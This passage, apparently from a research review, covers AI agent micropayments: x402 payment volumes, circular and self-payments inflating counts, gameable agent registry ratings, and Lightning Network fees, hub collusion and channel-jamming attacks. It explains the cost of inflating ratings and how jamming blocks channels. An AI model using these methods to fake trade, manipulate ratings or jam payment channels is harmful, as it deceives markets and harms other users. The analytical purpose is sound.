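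Flat rates become riskier for sellers when the subscribers are agents, because agents can keep sending requests all night without needing sleep. Sellers of scraping or computing would probably have to cap use or go back to charging by the unit.

Odlyzko's other main argument is that sellers earn more from bundles, and it applies whether a person or a program is buying. Suppose one agent values a company's filings at three cents and its share prices at one cent, and another agent values them the other way around. If the items are sold separately, the best price is three cents each, which brings in six cents in total. A bundle of both at four cents sells to both agents and brings in eight. This works because supplying another copy of the data costs almost nothing. If each item cost two cents to supply, separate sales would leave a profit of two cents and the bundle would leave none. Sellers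 of data therefore have a better reason to bundle than sellers of computing do.

Sellers have long charged for small amounts without taking small payments. An electricity company meters every unit and sends one bill, and Odlyzko doesn't count this as a micropayment system. Agents can buy the same way if their principals open accounts. Levine notes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that Firecrawl, which sells web scraping at a cent per query over x402, also accepts cards. Levine, a partner at an investment firm with a cryptocurrency arm, says the attraction of x402 is that an agent can try a service once without an account or a subscription. If so, micropayments will be most useful between strangers, where a seller's reputation offers the least protection.

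### When approval costs more than the purchase

Szabo's problem returns when a person has to approve each payment. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* assumes that a confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds and values the user's time at $25 an hour. Each approval then costs 3 to 10 cents of the user's time, three to ten times the price of a one-cent call. It adds about 7% to 20% to the average x402 payment in May 2026, which was 52 cents. CryptoSlate didn't time real users, and the estimate leaves out the value of any mistakes users would catch.

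First Virtual, one of the first online payment companies, made customers confirm every payment by e-mail. It withdrew the system in early 1998, and an analyst quoted in ZDNet News' *Credit cards crushing virtual cash* (1998) said the system "put way too much burden on the consumer". Base MCP, a tool released in May 2026 that connects agents to cryptocurrency wallets, similarly lets an agent propose an x402 payment but requires the user to approve it.

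The usual alternative to approving each payment is to approve a budget and a set of rules. PayWord's design let a broker limit a customer's daily spending, and AP2's mandates can set price ceilings and time limits. If one 15-second approval covers 1,000 calls, the approver's time costs about a hundredth of a cent per call. Choosing sensible rules takes longer. Ten minutes would cost about $4, which is a lot for a single $10 job but only 1.4% of the total if the same rules cover a $10 job every day for a month.

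A budget caps what the principal can lose, but it doesn't guarantee good value. If colluding sellers raise the price of a page from one cent to three, a $10 budget buys 333 pages instead of 1,000.

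## What payment records show about agents' purchases

Judging by the number of payments, the reluctance that kept people away from micropayments doesn't hold back software. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that Chainalysis, which analyzes blockchain records, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis checked received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers are funding continuing work and not just trying out x402.

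A recorded payment may not be a real purchase, because anyone can pay themselves, and under x402 the facilitator covers the gas fees. Ling and colleagues looked for such self-payments among 136.7 million payments on Base between September 17, 2025, and June 23, 2026, and found that 85% stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets.

### Finding the payments

Blockchain records don't label x402 payments. The USDC contract records an event whenever someone uses a signed authorization, as x402 does, but other services use these authorizations too. Counting all of these events gives 140.3 million payments worth $772 million. Ling and colleagues kept only payments submitted by one of 30 known facilitators, which left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. This removed less than 3% of the payments but 94% of the money, so any dollar figure for x402 depends heavily on which services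 the researcher accepts as facilitators.

The average payment was about 32 cents. Gas cost about a quarter of a cent per payment, or an estimated $355,583 in total, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A second estimate, from a broader sample of receipts, was about $143,000. On the main estimate, someone with enough money to circulate could reproduce the entire record for less than 1% of its face value in gas fees, which the facilitators would pay.

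### Why honest software looks like fake trade

Investigators of wash trading usually look for wallets that trade around the clock, at regular intervals or in identical amounts, and for groups of wallets funded from the same source. An honest agent can fit all of these patterns. For example, it might buy a page for one cent every ten seconds all night, using a wallet that its developer funded along with a thousand others.

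Ling and colleagues therefore ask mainly whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's group. Suppose one account funds a hundred wallets, they all pay the same seller, and the seller sends the money back to that account. No outsider has been paid. It is normal for a company that runs agents to fund many wallets, but an x402 purchase doesn't send the seller's earnings back to the buyer's funder, so somebody has to make that transfer separately.

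To find the groups, the researchers linked wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had improbably similar addresses. They didn't link wallets just because the same exchange had funded them. They then sorted every payment into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who pays whom | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or money circulates in a group that sends nothing outside | 21.20% | 54.08% | $0.82 |
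| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | $0.63 |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, averaging 1.3 cents each. That address sent 98.34% of the $415,765 it received back to the account that had funded the wallets. The other $6,917 went elsewhere, so the researchers classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious. If the operator was trying to look busy, each payment cost it about a fiftieth of a cent.

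Services have a reason to inflate their payment counts because a public index, x402scan, ranks them by completed payments. Promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens have a reason too, since they point to x402's volume. The reasoning in the section on theory implies that fake trade should shrink when it becomes more expensive. On January 1, 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of daily payments dropped by about 684,000. This was the start of the largest lasting fall in the period. Some big groups shut down within days of the change, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall the fee caused.

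The number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The earlier growth therefore did not come from new customers either.

These results also weaken Chainalysis's evidence of real use. Wallets in the fictitious tier stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for wallets that paid services listed in Coinbase's directory, so a wallet that someone keeps refilling could belong to a circular scheme as easily as to a loyal customer. Quick first spending is also ambiguous, because in another large group 70% of the wallets made their first payment on the same day, as if someone had set them up together.

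### Fake trade or bookkeeping

A company that manages wallets for other people's agents could produce the same payment pattern as lnpay, because it would fund hundreds of wallets from one account, collect their payments at one address, and settle with its customers off the blockchain. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page when describing how such custodial services work. The internal payments may therefore reflect real purchases by real customers.

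The researchers reply that the payments still don't represent independent trade, just as entries in Stripe's internal ledger aren't sales by merchants. That is a good reason not to count the payments as adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone faked them. In lnpay's case, the money looks circular, because only $314 of the $1.26 million the wallets received through x402 came from outside the group. But the blockchain wouldn't show any payments that customers made to the company by card.

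The grouping is fairly reliable. The three largest internal groups made 51% of all payments, and each shows at least two separate signs of being linked. If a shared funder alone doesn't count as a link, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85% to 72%. Leaving the lnpay group out of the total instead reduces it to 62%. Most of the recorded payments are therefore poor evidence of independent trade, but only about a fifth can be shown to be fake.

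### Little trade, many listings

The internal and unattributed payments total $20.3 million, which is the most that independent trade could have been worth. Of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments, only $187,861 went to sellers in Coinbase's directory. The rest went to addresses that the researchers couldn't name, which might be private services or ordinary wallets. Independent trade on Base was therefore worth between $20,000 and $2.2 million a month. Even the lower figure isn't certain, because a buyer and a seller can belong to the same person without leaving a visible link.

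Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by training models on 438 wallets that human reviewers had labeled. The models classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This adds little, since the reviewers may have assumed that anything repetitive is fake, a bias the researchers warn about.

The directory has worse problems than the payment record. In June 2026, its 25,163 offers on Base led to 811 payees. Two sites that generate offers from templates had made 77% of the listings and together earned about $2,234, or 11 cents per listing. Only 624 of the payees had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. Some of the 624 may never have had a customer, since new sellers make the first paid call themselves. When the researchers sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 returned a price.

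An agent that picked an offer at random would choose one from the two template sites about three-quarters of the time. Ranking offers by use should move such offers down the list. The payees with the most listings are mostly not the ones that earn the most. None of the ten payees with at least 100 listings had earned $100,000, and the six payees that had earned more than that each listed at most 58 offers.

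The directory has kept growing. In July, x402station (2026), a small tracking service, found 102,793 listed endpoints (addresses that accept requests) with 661,060 reported calls in 30 days, an average of about six calls per endpoint.

### Why the other counts disagree

Estimates of x402's monthly volume run from a few thousand dollars to $2.6 billion. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, reached the highest figure in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by counting every payment made by signed USDC authorization on five networks in August. Of that money, 88% went to a single contract on the Arbitrum network that moves USDC from one blockchain to another and has nothing to do with agents buying services.

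Bitquery attributes very small payments to agents, and two repeating patterns make up 83% of these payments. On Base, one wallet made 13.2 million payments to one address over 52 days, about three a second, at roughly 0.7 cents each. On the Polygon network, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen addresses, for about $57,000 in all. Without these two patterns, Bitquery counts about 2.2 million agent payments a month. Nothing on the blockchain shows whether the wallet on Base is a heavy user of a real service or a program paying its owner.

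One such wallet can change how the whole market looks. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11.64 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August and concludes that x402 has "an active payment market". It doesn't screen out circular trade. At the pace Bitquery measured, the busy wallet alone would have made about two fifths of those payments, if its payments went through facilitators on the paper's list.

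The two studies also define an x402 payment differently, which greatly changes the total value. Jin and colleagues counted payments worth $639,000, whereas Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments on Base in August, worth $35.9 million. The numbers of payments are similar, but Bitquery includes larger ones from other services that use the same kind of authorization, such as a merchant checkout.

Two analyses seem to disagree about how concentrated payments on Solana are. Bitquery calls Solana the one network that behaves like a market, because no seller took more than 5.4% of a day's tiny payments. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient took 65% of the x402 payments there. Solana has no equivalent of the USDC event on Base, so Bitquery counted any payment of a cent or less whose network fee someone else had covered, which it acknowledges also catches spam. Ling and colleagues counted only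 payments through known facilitators, so their result is better evidence about x402, although their data end in June.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tries to separate agents from other software. Hodge starts with $52.7 million in payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, close to the $53.2 million that Ling and colleagues found on Base and Solana. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million. This amount may still include a lot of circular trade, because a group like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, could pass all three screens.

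Hodge then applies two tests. Payers pass the looser one if their payments average less than a dollar and vary in price. These payers account for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. To pass the stricter one, payers must also keep this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. Those who pass it account for 0.6%, or about $154,000. Hodge puts the agents' volume at $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which fits the stricter test.

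Hodge concedes that both tests could miss real agents, because the payments of an agent with a single purpose look like a script's. An agent that buys only web pages from Firecrawl at a cent each fails the price test, even if a language model chooses every page. The price test can also pass wallets it shouldn't. The busy wallet on Base had paid 183,820 different prices to its one seller, so it would pass without ever having compared two services. The 7.5% and 0.6% are therefore not firm upper and lower limits.

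Artemis, another data company, filters out wallets that pay themselves or pass money in a circle. Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, $3 million from blockchain data, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. *A402* gives the same $24 million as the total for x402's first seven months, so the website's figure may not have been monthly. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that Artemis flagged an average of 64% of payments between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its exact rules secret so that projects can't evade them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

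The newest figures are no larger. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (October 12, 2026) traced $32,900 from 5,620 buyers to listed sellers on Base over 30 days. x402intel calls this a minimum because it can't identify every seller. But payments to listed sellers may not be independent. In Ling and colleagues' data, only 1.4% of the $13.3 million paid to listed services was unattributed. In late October, ASPERN's tracker page *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* reported that 446 addresses had made 87% of the agent payments it had read, and that about half of all payers had paid only once.

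The table puts the main estimates on a monthly basis.

| Source | Period and networks | What it counts | Approximate dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026, five networks | All payments by signed USDC authorization | 2.6 billion |
| Ling and colleagues, upper limit | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | x402 payments not provably fictitious | 2.2 million |
| Levine, from Artemis | One 30-day period | x402 payments after a filter for circular trade | 1.6 million |
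| Jin and colleagues | July 2026, Base | All payments through known facilitators | 639,000 |
| Hodge, looser test | May 2025 to September 2026, three networks | Screened payments from possible agents | 120,000 |
| x402intel | 30 days to October 12, 2026, Base | Payments traced to listed sellers | 33,000 |
| Ling and colleagues, lower limit | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | Unattributed payments to listed sellers | 20,000 |
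| Hodge, stricter test | May 2025 to September 2026, three networks | Screened payments from likely agents | 10,000 |

In Bitquery's data, the median seller on Base received only $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August. But about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that took at least ten payments in July were still being paid in August. This could be the start of a steady trade, although circular payments could also continue from month to month.

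### Registries full of empty names

Under Hodge's stricter test, a listing in a public registry counts as evidence that a payer is an agent. These registries follow a standard called ERC-8004 and opened on Ethereum in January 2026, then on other blockchains soon after. They give each agent a lasting identity and let others rate it, so an agent could check them before paying a stranger.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13. A valid description listing at least one service existed for 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no description. By late October, ASPERN had read nearly 1.7 million registrations across more networks, of which 12% had a readable description.

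The ratings are no more reliable. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything, and depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever sent a USDC payment of the kind that x402 uses. Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by opening another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues traced the first deposit into each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of wallets whose first deposits came from the same source. These groups contained 91% of the reviewers on Base, 74% on Ethereum and 59% on BNB Smart Chain. A shared source is weaker evidence than a closed loop of payments, because unrelated customers of the same exchange can share a source. But the reviewers in the largest groups also rated long lists of agents with the same scores and tags. Without the flagged ratings, 87%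 of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

Changing an agent's score is easy because the registry's own summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to t. For an agent with nine ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 180 raises the average to 90. The registry doesn't limit ratings to 100, so it accepts this. With a limit of 100, the same change would take n(t − m) / (100 − t) = 9 perfect ratings. Each rating costs about 0.27 cents in gas on Base, so the nine would cost less than three cents. The median agent needs only one to reach 90.

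It's less clear who benefits from the flagged ratings. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the typical score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by nine on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. That doesn't look like simple self-promotion by sellers. Xiong and colleagues suspect automated mass rating, and they don't claim that anyone has lost money because of it.

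Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable interaction, such as an x402 payment. Ling and colleagues' findings suggest that this alone would do little to stop sellers who buy from themselves. Xiong and colleagues also propose a deposit that reviewers would lose after a successful dispute, and this would be harder to get around.

### What a ledger leaves out

A blockchain doesn't record who decided to buy, so a payment made by a language model can look the same as one made by a simple script or a person clicking a button. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used blockchain database, still classifies these payments with "high" confidence as commerce between businesses.

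Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning no change. The median was 0.79 for frequent payers of listed services, compared with 0.12 in the internal groups and 0.08 in the fictitious tier. People's working hours therefore seem to shape much of the trade with listed services. This pattern would result either from an agent that buys data whenever its principal gives it a task or from a person running a script.

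The records also don't show whether the buyer received anything. The web page or translation is sent over the ordinary internet, so a payment for made-up text looks like any other. Bitquery found one partial exception, a merchant checkout on Base that holds the buyer's money before releasing it to the seller. In August, sellers collected 168,413 of 168,506 payments, and buyers received 70 refunds. Bitquery infers that buyers were satisfied, but these figures are weak evidence about one-cent purchases, because most of the payments went through a processor with an average sale of about $32, large enough for a person to complain about. *A402* (2026) proposes a payment channel that would tie each payment to the execution of the service, which x402 doesn't do.

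These counts leave out most purchases made by card or through systems that settle in batches, so agents may buy much more than x402 records show.

The records also provide almost no evidence about collusion or price wars, because they give the amount of each payment but not what it was for or what the service cost to provide. Sellers can compete on price only if they want the same customers, but among the 40 busiest payees in Ling and colleagues' data, the typical pair had no paying wallet in common.

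## Fees and routing on the Lightning Network

The x402 records show what agents paid but very little about how sellers set their prices. Sellers on Bitcoin's Lightning Network post their prices publicly, although payments there are private. These sellers are computers called nodes, and since 2018 thousands of them have forwarded small bitcoin payments in return for routing fees. The buyer is also a program, a wallet that picks the route and accepts the fees without asking anyone.

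The Lightning Network has years of public prices from a market in which software sells a cheap service to other software. Its nodes aren't AI agents, and most of them charge fees their operators entered by hand or follow a simple rule.

### How a payment crosses the network

Two parties open a payment channel by recording a joint deposit on the Bitcoin blockchain. Suppose an agent's wallet and a node, A, each deposit 100,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), giving the channel a capacity of 200,000 satoshis. To pay A 30,000, the wallet signs a new division of the deposit, with 70,000 for itself and 130,000 for A. The two can repeat this any number of times, and nothing more goes onto the blockchain until one of them closes the channel.

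Opening a channel with every seller would be expensive, because each one requires a blockchain transaction and ties up money. Wallets therefore reach most sellers through other people's channels. A payment of 10,000 satoshis through A and another node, B, works like this:

1. The seller picks a random number as a secret and sends the wallet its hash. As in PayWord, nobody can work backward from the hash to the secret.
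2. The wallet sets aside about 10,005 satoshis in its channel with A. A can claim them only by showing the secret before a deadline.
3. A makes the same offer to B for about 10,002.5 satoshis, and B makes it to the seller for 10,000. Each offer has an earlier deadline than the one before it.
4. The seller shows B the secret and collects 10,000 satoshis. B uses the secret to collect from A, and A uses it to collect from the wallet.

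A and B keep about 2.5 satoshis each. If the seller never shows the secret, all three offers expire and nobody pays anything, so the payment goes through in every channel or in none.

The wallet chooses the route from a public map of channels, which lists their capacities and fees. The map doesn't show how the two parties currently split the funds in each channel, because anyone who could watch the balances change could work out who had paid whom. If B has only 6,000 satoshis left on its side of the channel to the seller, it can't pass on 10,000, and the attempt fails. The wallet then tries another route and pays no fee for the failed attempt.

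### Why a fixed fee penalizes small payments

Each node on the route charges

fee = base fee + rate × amount

The usual default base fee is one satoshi. *TRIM* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) reports a median rate of 150 parts per million (0.015%) in August 2026. At these values, the fee on 10,000 satoshis is 1 + 0.00015 × 10,000 = 2.5 satoshis.

| Payment (satoshis) | Fee for one node (satoshis) | Fee as a share of the payment |
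|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0015 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 1.015 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.025% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 0.016% |

At a bitcoin price of $100,000, ten satoshis are worth one cent. Two nodes would then charge fees of 20% on a one-cent purchase but only 0.05% on a $10 purchase.

A node has a reason to charge a fixed base fee, because forwarding ten satoshis takes about as much work as forwarding 10,000, and a channel can hold only a limited number of pending payments, whatever their size. Without a base fee, a node charging 150 parts per million would earn 0.0015 satoshis for forwarding a one-cent payment.

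### Years of selling below cost

Hardly anyone made money from routing in 2019. Béres, Seres and Benczúr (2019), in *A Cryptoeconomic Traffic Analysis of Bitcoin's Lightning Network*, simulated traffic on 40 daily snapshots of the real network. They couldn't see actual payments, so they invented 5,000 a day, each for 60,000 satoshis (then about $5), with 80% going to merchants. Every payment took the cheapest available route. They chose these numbers to match the traffic and income published by LNBIG, an operator with 25 nodes and about half of the network's capacity.

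In the simulation, LNBIG earned about 5,900 satoshis (50 cents) a day from channels worth roughly $4.5 million, a return of 0.004% a year. It would have had to charge about 1,240 times as much to earn 5%. The most profitable operator, rompert.com, earned 3.5% a year, but it charged 7% to carry a $5 payment.

Most channels still charged their software's default fee, one satoshi plus one part per million of the payment, so a price war wasn't the main reason fees were low. For the 50 highest-earning routers, on average at least 30% of the traffic had no other route, so they could have charged much more for it. Béres and colleagues describe most operators as altruistic. An agent instructed to maximize profit would behave differently, so these years of low fees aren't a good guide to whether agents will undercut one another until prices collapse.

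Fees have risen since then. Sun and colleagues followed the largest nodes through 336 snapshots from 2019 to 2023 and found that the median rate rose from one part per million to between 149 and 197. They estimate that the 40 largest nodes still earn only 0.03% to 0.17% a year from routing at current fees, though this is a rough check based on the number of payments in August 2023.

### Why traffic gathers at a few hubs

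A few well-connected nodes, or hubs, carry most of the traffic. Tochner, Zohar and Schmid (2019), in *Hijacking Routes in Payment Channel Networks*, found that nearly 60% of routes passed through five nodes and 80% through ten.

One reason channels became concentrated on well-connected nodes was the software that new nodes ran. *On the Impact of Attachment Strategies for Payment Channel Networks* (Lange, Rohrer and Tschorsch, 2021) explains that earlier versions of LND, the most common node program, could open channels automatically and favored the nodes that already had the most channels. This can make sense for a newcomer, because it leads to short routes. But in the paper's simulations, when many newcomers followed strategies that favor central nodes, the whole network had lower success rates and higher fees than it could have had. This is a market-level failure, since every node did what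 its owner wanted. AI agents that run the same language model might similarly crowd around the same few sellers.

Tochner and colleagues describe an attacker who opens channels, attracts payments by charging lower fees than other nodes, and then refuses to forward them. Wallets can guard against this by choosing less predictable routes, but this means paying higher fees.

A hub can be large without being indispensable. When Béres and colleagues removed all 25 of LNBIG's nodes from their simulation, the share of failed payments rose only from 38.2% to 41.7%. Avoiding all the hubs at once would be much harder. In Sun and colleagues' simulation of the 2026 network, 35% of the money that passed through the 40 largest hubs had no route around them.

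### Channels that run dry

Payments flow mostly from buyers to sellers, so the channels that lead to popular sellers run out of money on the paying side. The owner can wait for payments in the opposite direction or pay for a blockchain transaction to refill the channel. Channels with low fees run out first, and traffic then moves to more expensive ones. In a simulation by Béres and colleagues, most of the large routers they examined earned more when the simulation took this into account. Buyers can therefore pay more even though no seller has raised its price.

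Sankagiri and Hajek (2025), in *Pricing for Routing and Flow-Control in Payment Channel Networks*, propose using prices to prevent this. Each channel follows the rule

new price = old price + step size × net flow

where the net flow is the amount that went one way minus the amount that went the other way. The price in the opposite direction is the same number with a minus sign, so the channel pays people to send money against the prevailing flow.

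The simplest example has three nodes in a row, A, B and C, with 50 units on each side of both channels. In every period, A and C each try to send the other 10 units through B, and B tries to send 10 units to each of them. If the network carries all of these payments, B runs out of money after five periods and can't forward anything. All four streams of payments stop, including the two between A and C, which had balanced each other. Under the pricing rule, B's own payments become more and more expensive until B stops making them. A and C keep paying each other, because the positive price on one channel cancels the negative price on the other.

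Sankagiri and Hajek prove that the prices settle if demand is steady and the steps are small, although channels may need refilling along the way. They tested the rule on networks of three to ten nodes. The rule doesn't deal with congestion, because they assume payments are small compared with the channels. They also assume every node follows the rule, even where a different price would earn it more. The result is therefore better evidence of what cooperative software could achieve than of what competing sellers would do.

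### The price level matters more than the balance

Some operators already use programs that charge more when a channel is running out of money and less once it fills up again. Sun and colleagues tested whether this adjustment or the general level of the fee matters more for revenue. They used the public network as it stood on August 4, 2026, with 5,507 nodes and 27,063 channels. Each run simulated 12,000 payments averaging 41,000 satoshis. The 40 largest hubs tried different fee policies while every other node kept its actual fees.

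The following results are for wallets that each remember only their own failed attempts.

| Rate charged by the 40 hubs | Hubs' revenue per run (satoshis) | Payments that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fees | 38,600 | 70% |
| 1,000 parts per million | 100,900 | 66% |
| 2,000 parts per million | 120,900 | 61% |
| 4,900 parts per million | 130,100 | 54% |

Adjusting the fee to the balance changed revenue by a few percent at most. At the actual fees, it mainly reduced the number of refills, by 5% in this version of the simulation and by 21% in one where all wallets shared their memory of failures. Sun and colleagues also calculated exact solutions for 144 single channels. The best fixed fee typically earned within 1.6% of the best possible policy, while a fixed fee half or twice as high typically lost about 40%.

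The peak near 5,000 parts per million comes from an assumption about senders. A simulated sender accepts a total fee rate of f with probability e^(−200f). A hub whose customers have no other route therefore earns revenue in proportion to

f × e^(−200f)

This is highest at f = 1/200, or 5,000 parts per million. Nobody knows how real senders would respond. Actual fees are below the peak in 97% of cases, so real senders may be more sensitive to price, or competition may be holding fees down. The finding that the level matters more than the balance is better supported, since it held in every variation the researchers tried on the 2026 network.

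### Could the hubs collude?

In this simulation, the 40 hubs more than triple their revenue by jointly charging fees of 4,900 parts per million. Senders' total benefit after fees falls by 16% to 18%, because fewer payments succeed and those that do cost more.

But 4,900 isn't a competitive price. When all the hubs charge it, the largest could increase its revenue by about 44% by cutting its rate to 2,000 and taking revenue from the other hubs. The high price would last only if the hubs expected to be punished for cutting their rates.

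The condition for collusion from the section on theory gives a rough idea of how patient they would have to be. Set the largest hub's revenue at the high price to 1. Undercutting the others brings in 1.44. Suppose the punishment is a return to the actual fees, and that this hub's revenue then falls in line with the group's, to 0.30. The hub keeps to the high price if

d ≥ (1.44 − 1) / (1.44 − 0.30) ≈ 0.39

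The largest nodes changed their fee levels about 1.7 times a year between 2019 and 2023, or roughly once every seven months. Even if rivals took that long to respond to a fee cut, an annual interest rate of 10% would give a discount factor of about 0.95, meaning the nodes would value profits after the response almost as much as immediate ones. Rivals would also easily notice a cut, because fees are public. So neither impatience nor secrecy would prevent the largest nodes from colluding.

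*Rational Economic Behaviours in the Bitcoin Lightning Network* (Carotti, Sguanci and Sidiropoulos, 2023) simulates nodes that pursue profit by trial and error. The simulation sent payments of 10,000 satoshis among the 1,000 largest nodes of January 2023. In each of 1,000 rounds, every node changed the fee on one channel at random and kept the change if it earned more. Average fees dropped sharply at first, because the experiment had replaced the existing fees, and then rose. When nodes instead closed one channel and opened another with a different partner, average fees fell.

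The difference between the two experiments suggests that fees stay low when buyers and sellers can easily form new connections. On Lightning, each new connection requires a blockchain transaction, so Carotti and colleagues expect higher routing fees whenever the blockchain is expensive to use. They also suggest that large nodes "form coalitions" when nobody can change partners, but the simulated nodes never communicate or agree on anything, and a node in a bottleneck can charge more on its own.

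None of these studies documents collusion on routing fees, and none tests for it directly. Some of the evidence would fit tacit collusion. After six months, the largest nodes had kept or extended 83% of their fee increases but only 60% of their cuts. But operators independently raising their fees from a near-zero default would produce the same pattern. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, seven of the nine hubs tested earned more by charging 1,000 parts per million even if no other node changed its fee, so they had no need to collude. A proper test would check whether hubs respond to a rival's fee cut by cutting their own fees, which the public record of fees would make possible.

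A program called CLBOSS sets a node's fee by starting from the median fee of its competitors. If most of those competitors also used CLBOSS, each copy would base its fee on the others' fees, and a high fee could persist without any operator having planned it.

### Blocking a channel for free

Because failed payments are free, an attacker can use them to block other people's channels, which is known as jamming. A Lightning channel can hold at most 483 pending payments. The attacker sends tiny payments to itself through other nodes and, as the recipient, withholds the secret. Each payment can stay pending until its deadline, and it takes up a place in every channel on its route, which can be up to 20 channels long. So 483 tiny payments can block every channel on the route, however much money those channels hold. The attacker cancels the payments before the deadline, owes no routing fees and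 starts again.

*Congestion Attacks in Payment Channel Networks* (2020) estimates that less than half a bitcoin could have indefinitely locked up channels holding most of the network's money. The attack worked against real node software in a test on a small private network. An attacker still has to open channels and tie up some money, but as with spam, this costs little compared with the business other people lose.

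*SCOOP* (2025) lists several defenses against jamming. Nodes can limit the number or total value of payments each neighbor has pending at once. They can also start newcomers with tight limits and relax them as the newcomers build a good record. This restricts honest newcomers too, which Friedman and Resnick would call paying dues. Finally, nodes can set a minimum payment size, which makes jamming more expensive but excludes the micropayments that Lightning is supposed to make possible.

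Lightning developers have also proposed upfront fees, which a sender would pay for every attempt, even failed ones. The right amount is hard to find, because a fee that noticeably burdens honest micropayments could still do little to deter a patient attacker. Suppose each node charges 0.05 satoshis per attempt. An honest wallet that needs four attempts through two nodes to deliver ten satoshis could pay an extra 0.4 satoshis, or 4%. An attacker whose payments stay pending for a full day could fill all 483 of a channel's slots for pending payments for about 24 satoshis a day.

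Upfront fees would also give nodes a reason to collect the money and then let the payment fail. Charging for the time a payment is pending would match the harm more closely, but nodes don't know the full route, so they would struggle to prove who caused the delay.

### Channels without intermediaries

Newer payment systems for agents use channels but no routing. In a session under the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the buyer makes a deposit for one seller and signs vouchers as it uses the service. MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of a language model priced at $0.000025 per token (a word or part of a word), with a deposit of $10. Each voucher states the total owed so far, so the buyer would sign for 2.5 cents after 1,000 tokens and 5 cents after 2,000. The seller checks the signatures itself, without using the blockchain, and needs to keep only the latest voucher, which it can redeem at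 any time. When the channel closes, the buyer gets back whatever it hasn't spent.

Paying in small steps also limits what either side can lose. If the seller stops delivering, the buyer stops signing, and at most one small installment is in dispute. An x402 buyer that pays $1 in advance for a long document risks the full $1.

Sessions save the most gas per call when they cover many calls. MPP's *An improved sessions experience* lists about 294,000 units of gas for opening a channel, 302,000 for a settlement and 63,000 for closing, assuming that both parties have used the system before. The total of 659,000 is 65,900 per call for ten calls and about 66 per call for 10,000.

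The developers of x402 announced a similar scheme on the protocol's blog, *Writing*, in May 2026. According to x402's *Batch Settlement*, the buyer again makes a deposit and signs vouchers for a growing total, and the seller redeems them in batches. In the one-cent purchase described at the start, each payment had its own settlement.

Neither scheme has routing fees, and strangers can't jam a channel that only the buyer and the seller use. But an agent needs a separate deposit for each seller. If it puts down $1 with each of 200 sellers and spends ten cents at each, it has tied up $200 to buy $20 worth of services. MPP channels also don't close automatically, so if the agent's software doesn't close them, the unspent $180 stays reserved until the channels expire or somebody else closes them. If an agent buys only one page from each seller, a session is worse than a single payment because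 each session has to be opened and closed.

An intermediary could let the agent use one deposit for many sellers, as a Lightning node does. Circle, which issues USDC, already runs a gateway that collects signed x402 payments and settles them together, which makes payments of less than a cent worth processing. If most agents came to rely on one such gateway, its owner would have the same power over fees and access as the owner of a Lightning hub.

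### Where agent markets differ

Free failed attempts are also a problem for x402, where Li and colleagues' tests resulted in unpaid deliveries. A seller of scraping or computing can lose more than a Lightning node because each unpaid job uses up resources.

Agents can change sellers more easily than Lightning users can. A Lightning wallet needs a channel, or a chain of channels, to reach a seller, while an x402 buyer needs only a web address. A new x402 seller also doesn't have to lock up money before it can compete. If Carotti and colleagues are right that new connections keep fees down, x402 sellers should find it harder to keep prices high than Lightning's hubs would. This advantage shrinks if agents pay through sessions, because money already deposited with one seller gives them a reason to stay.

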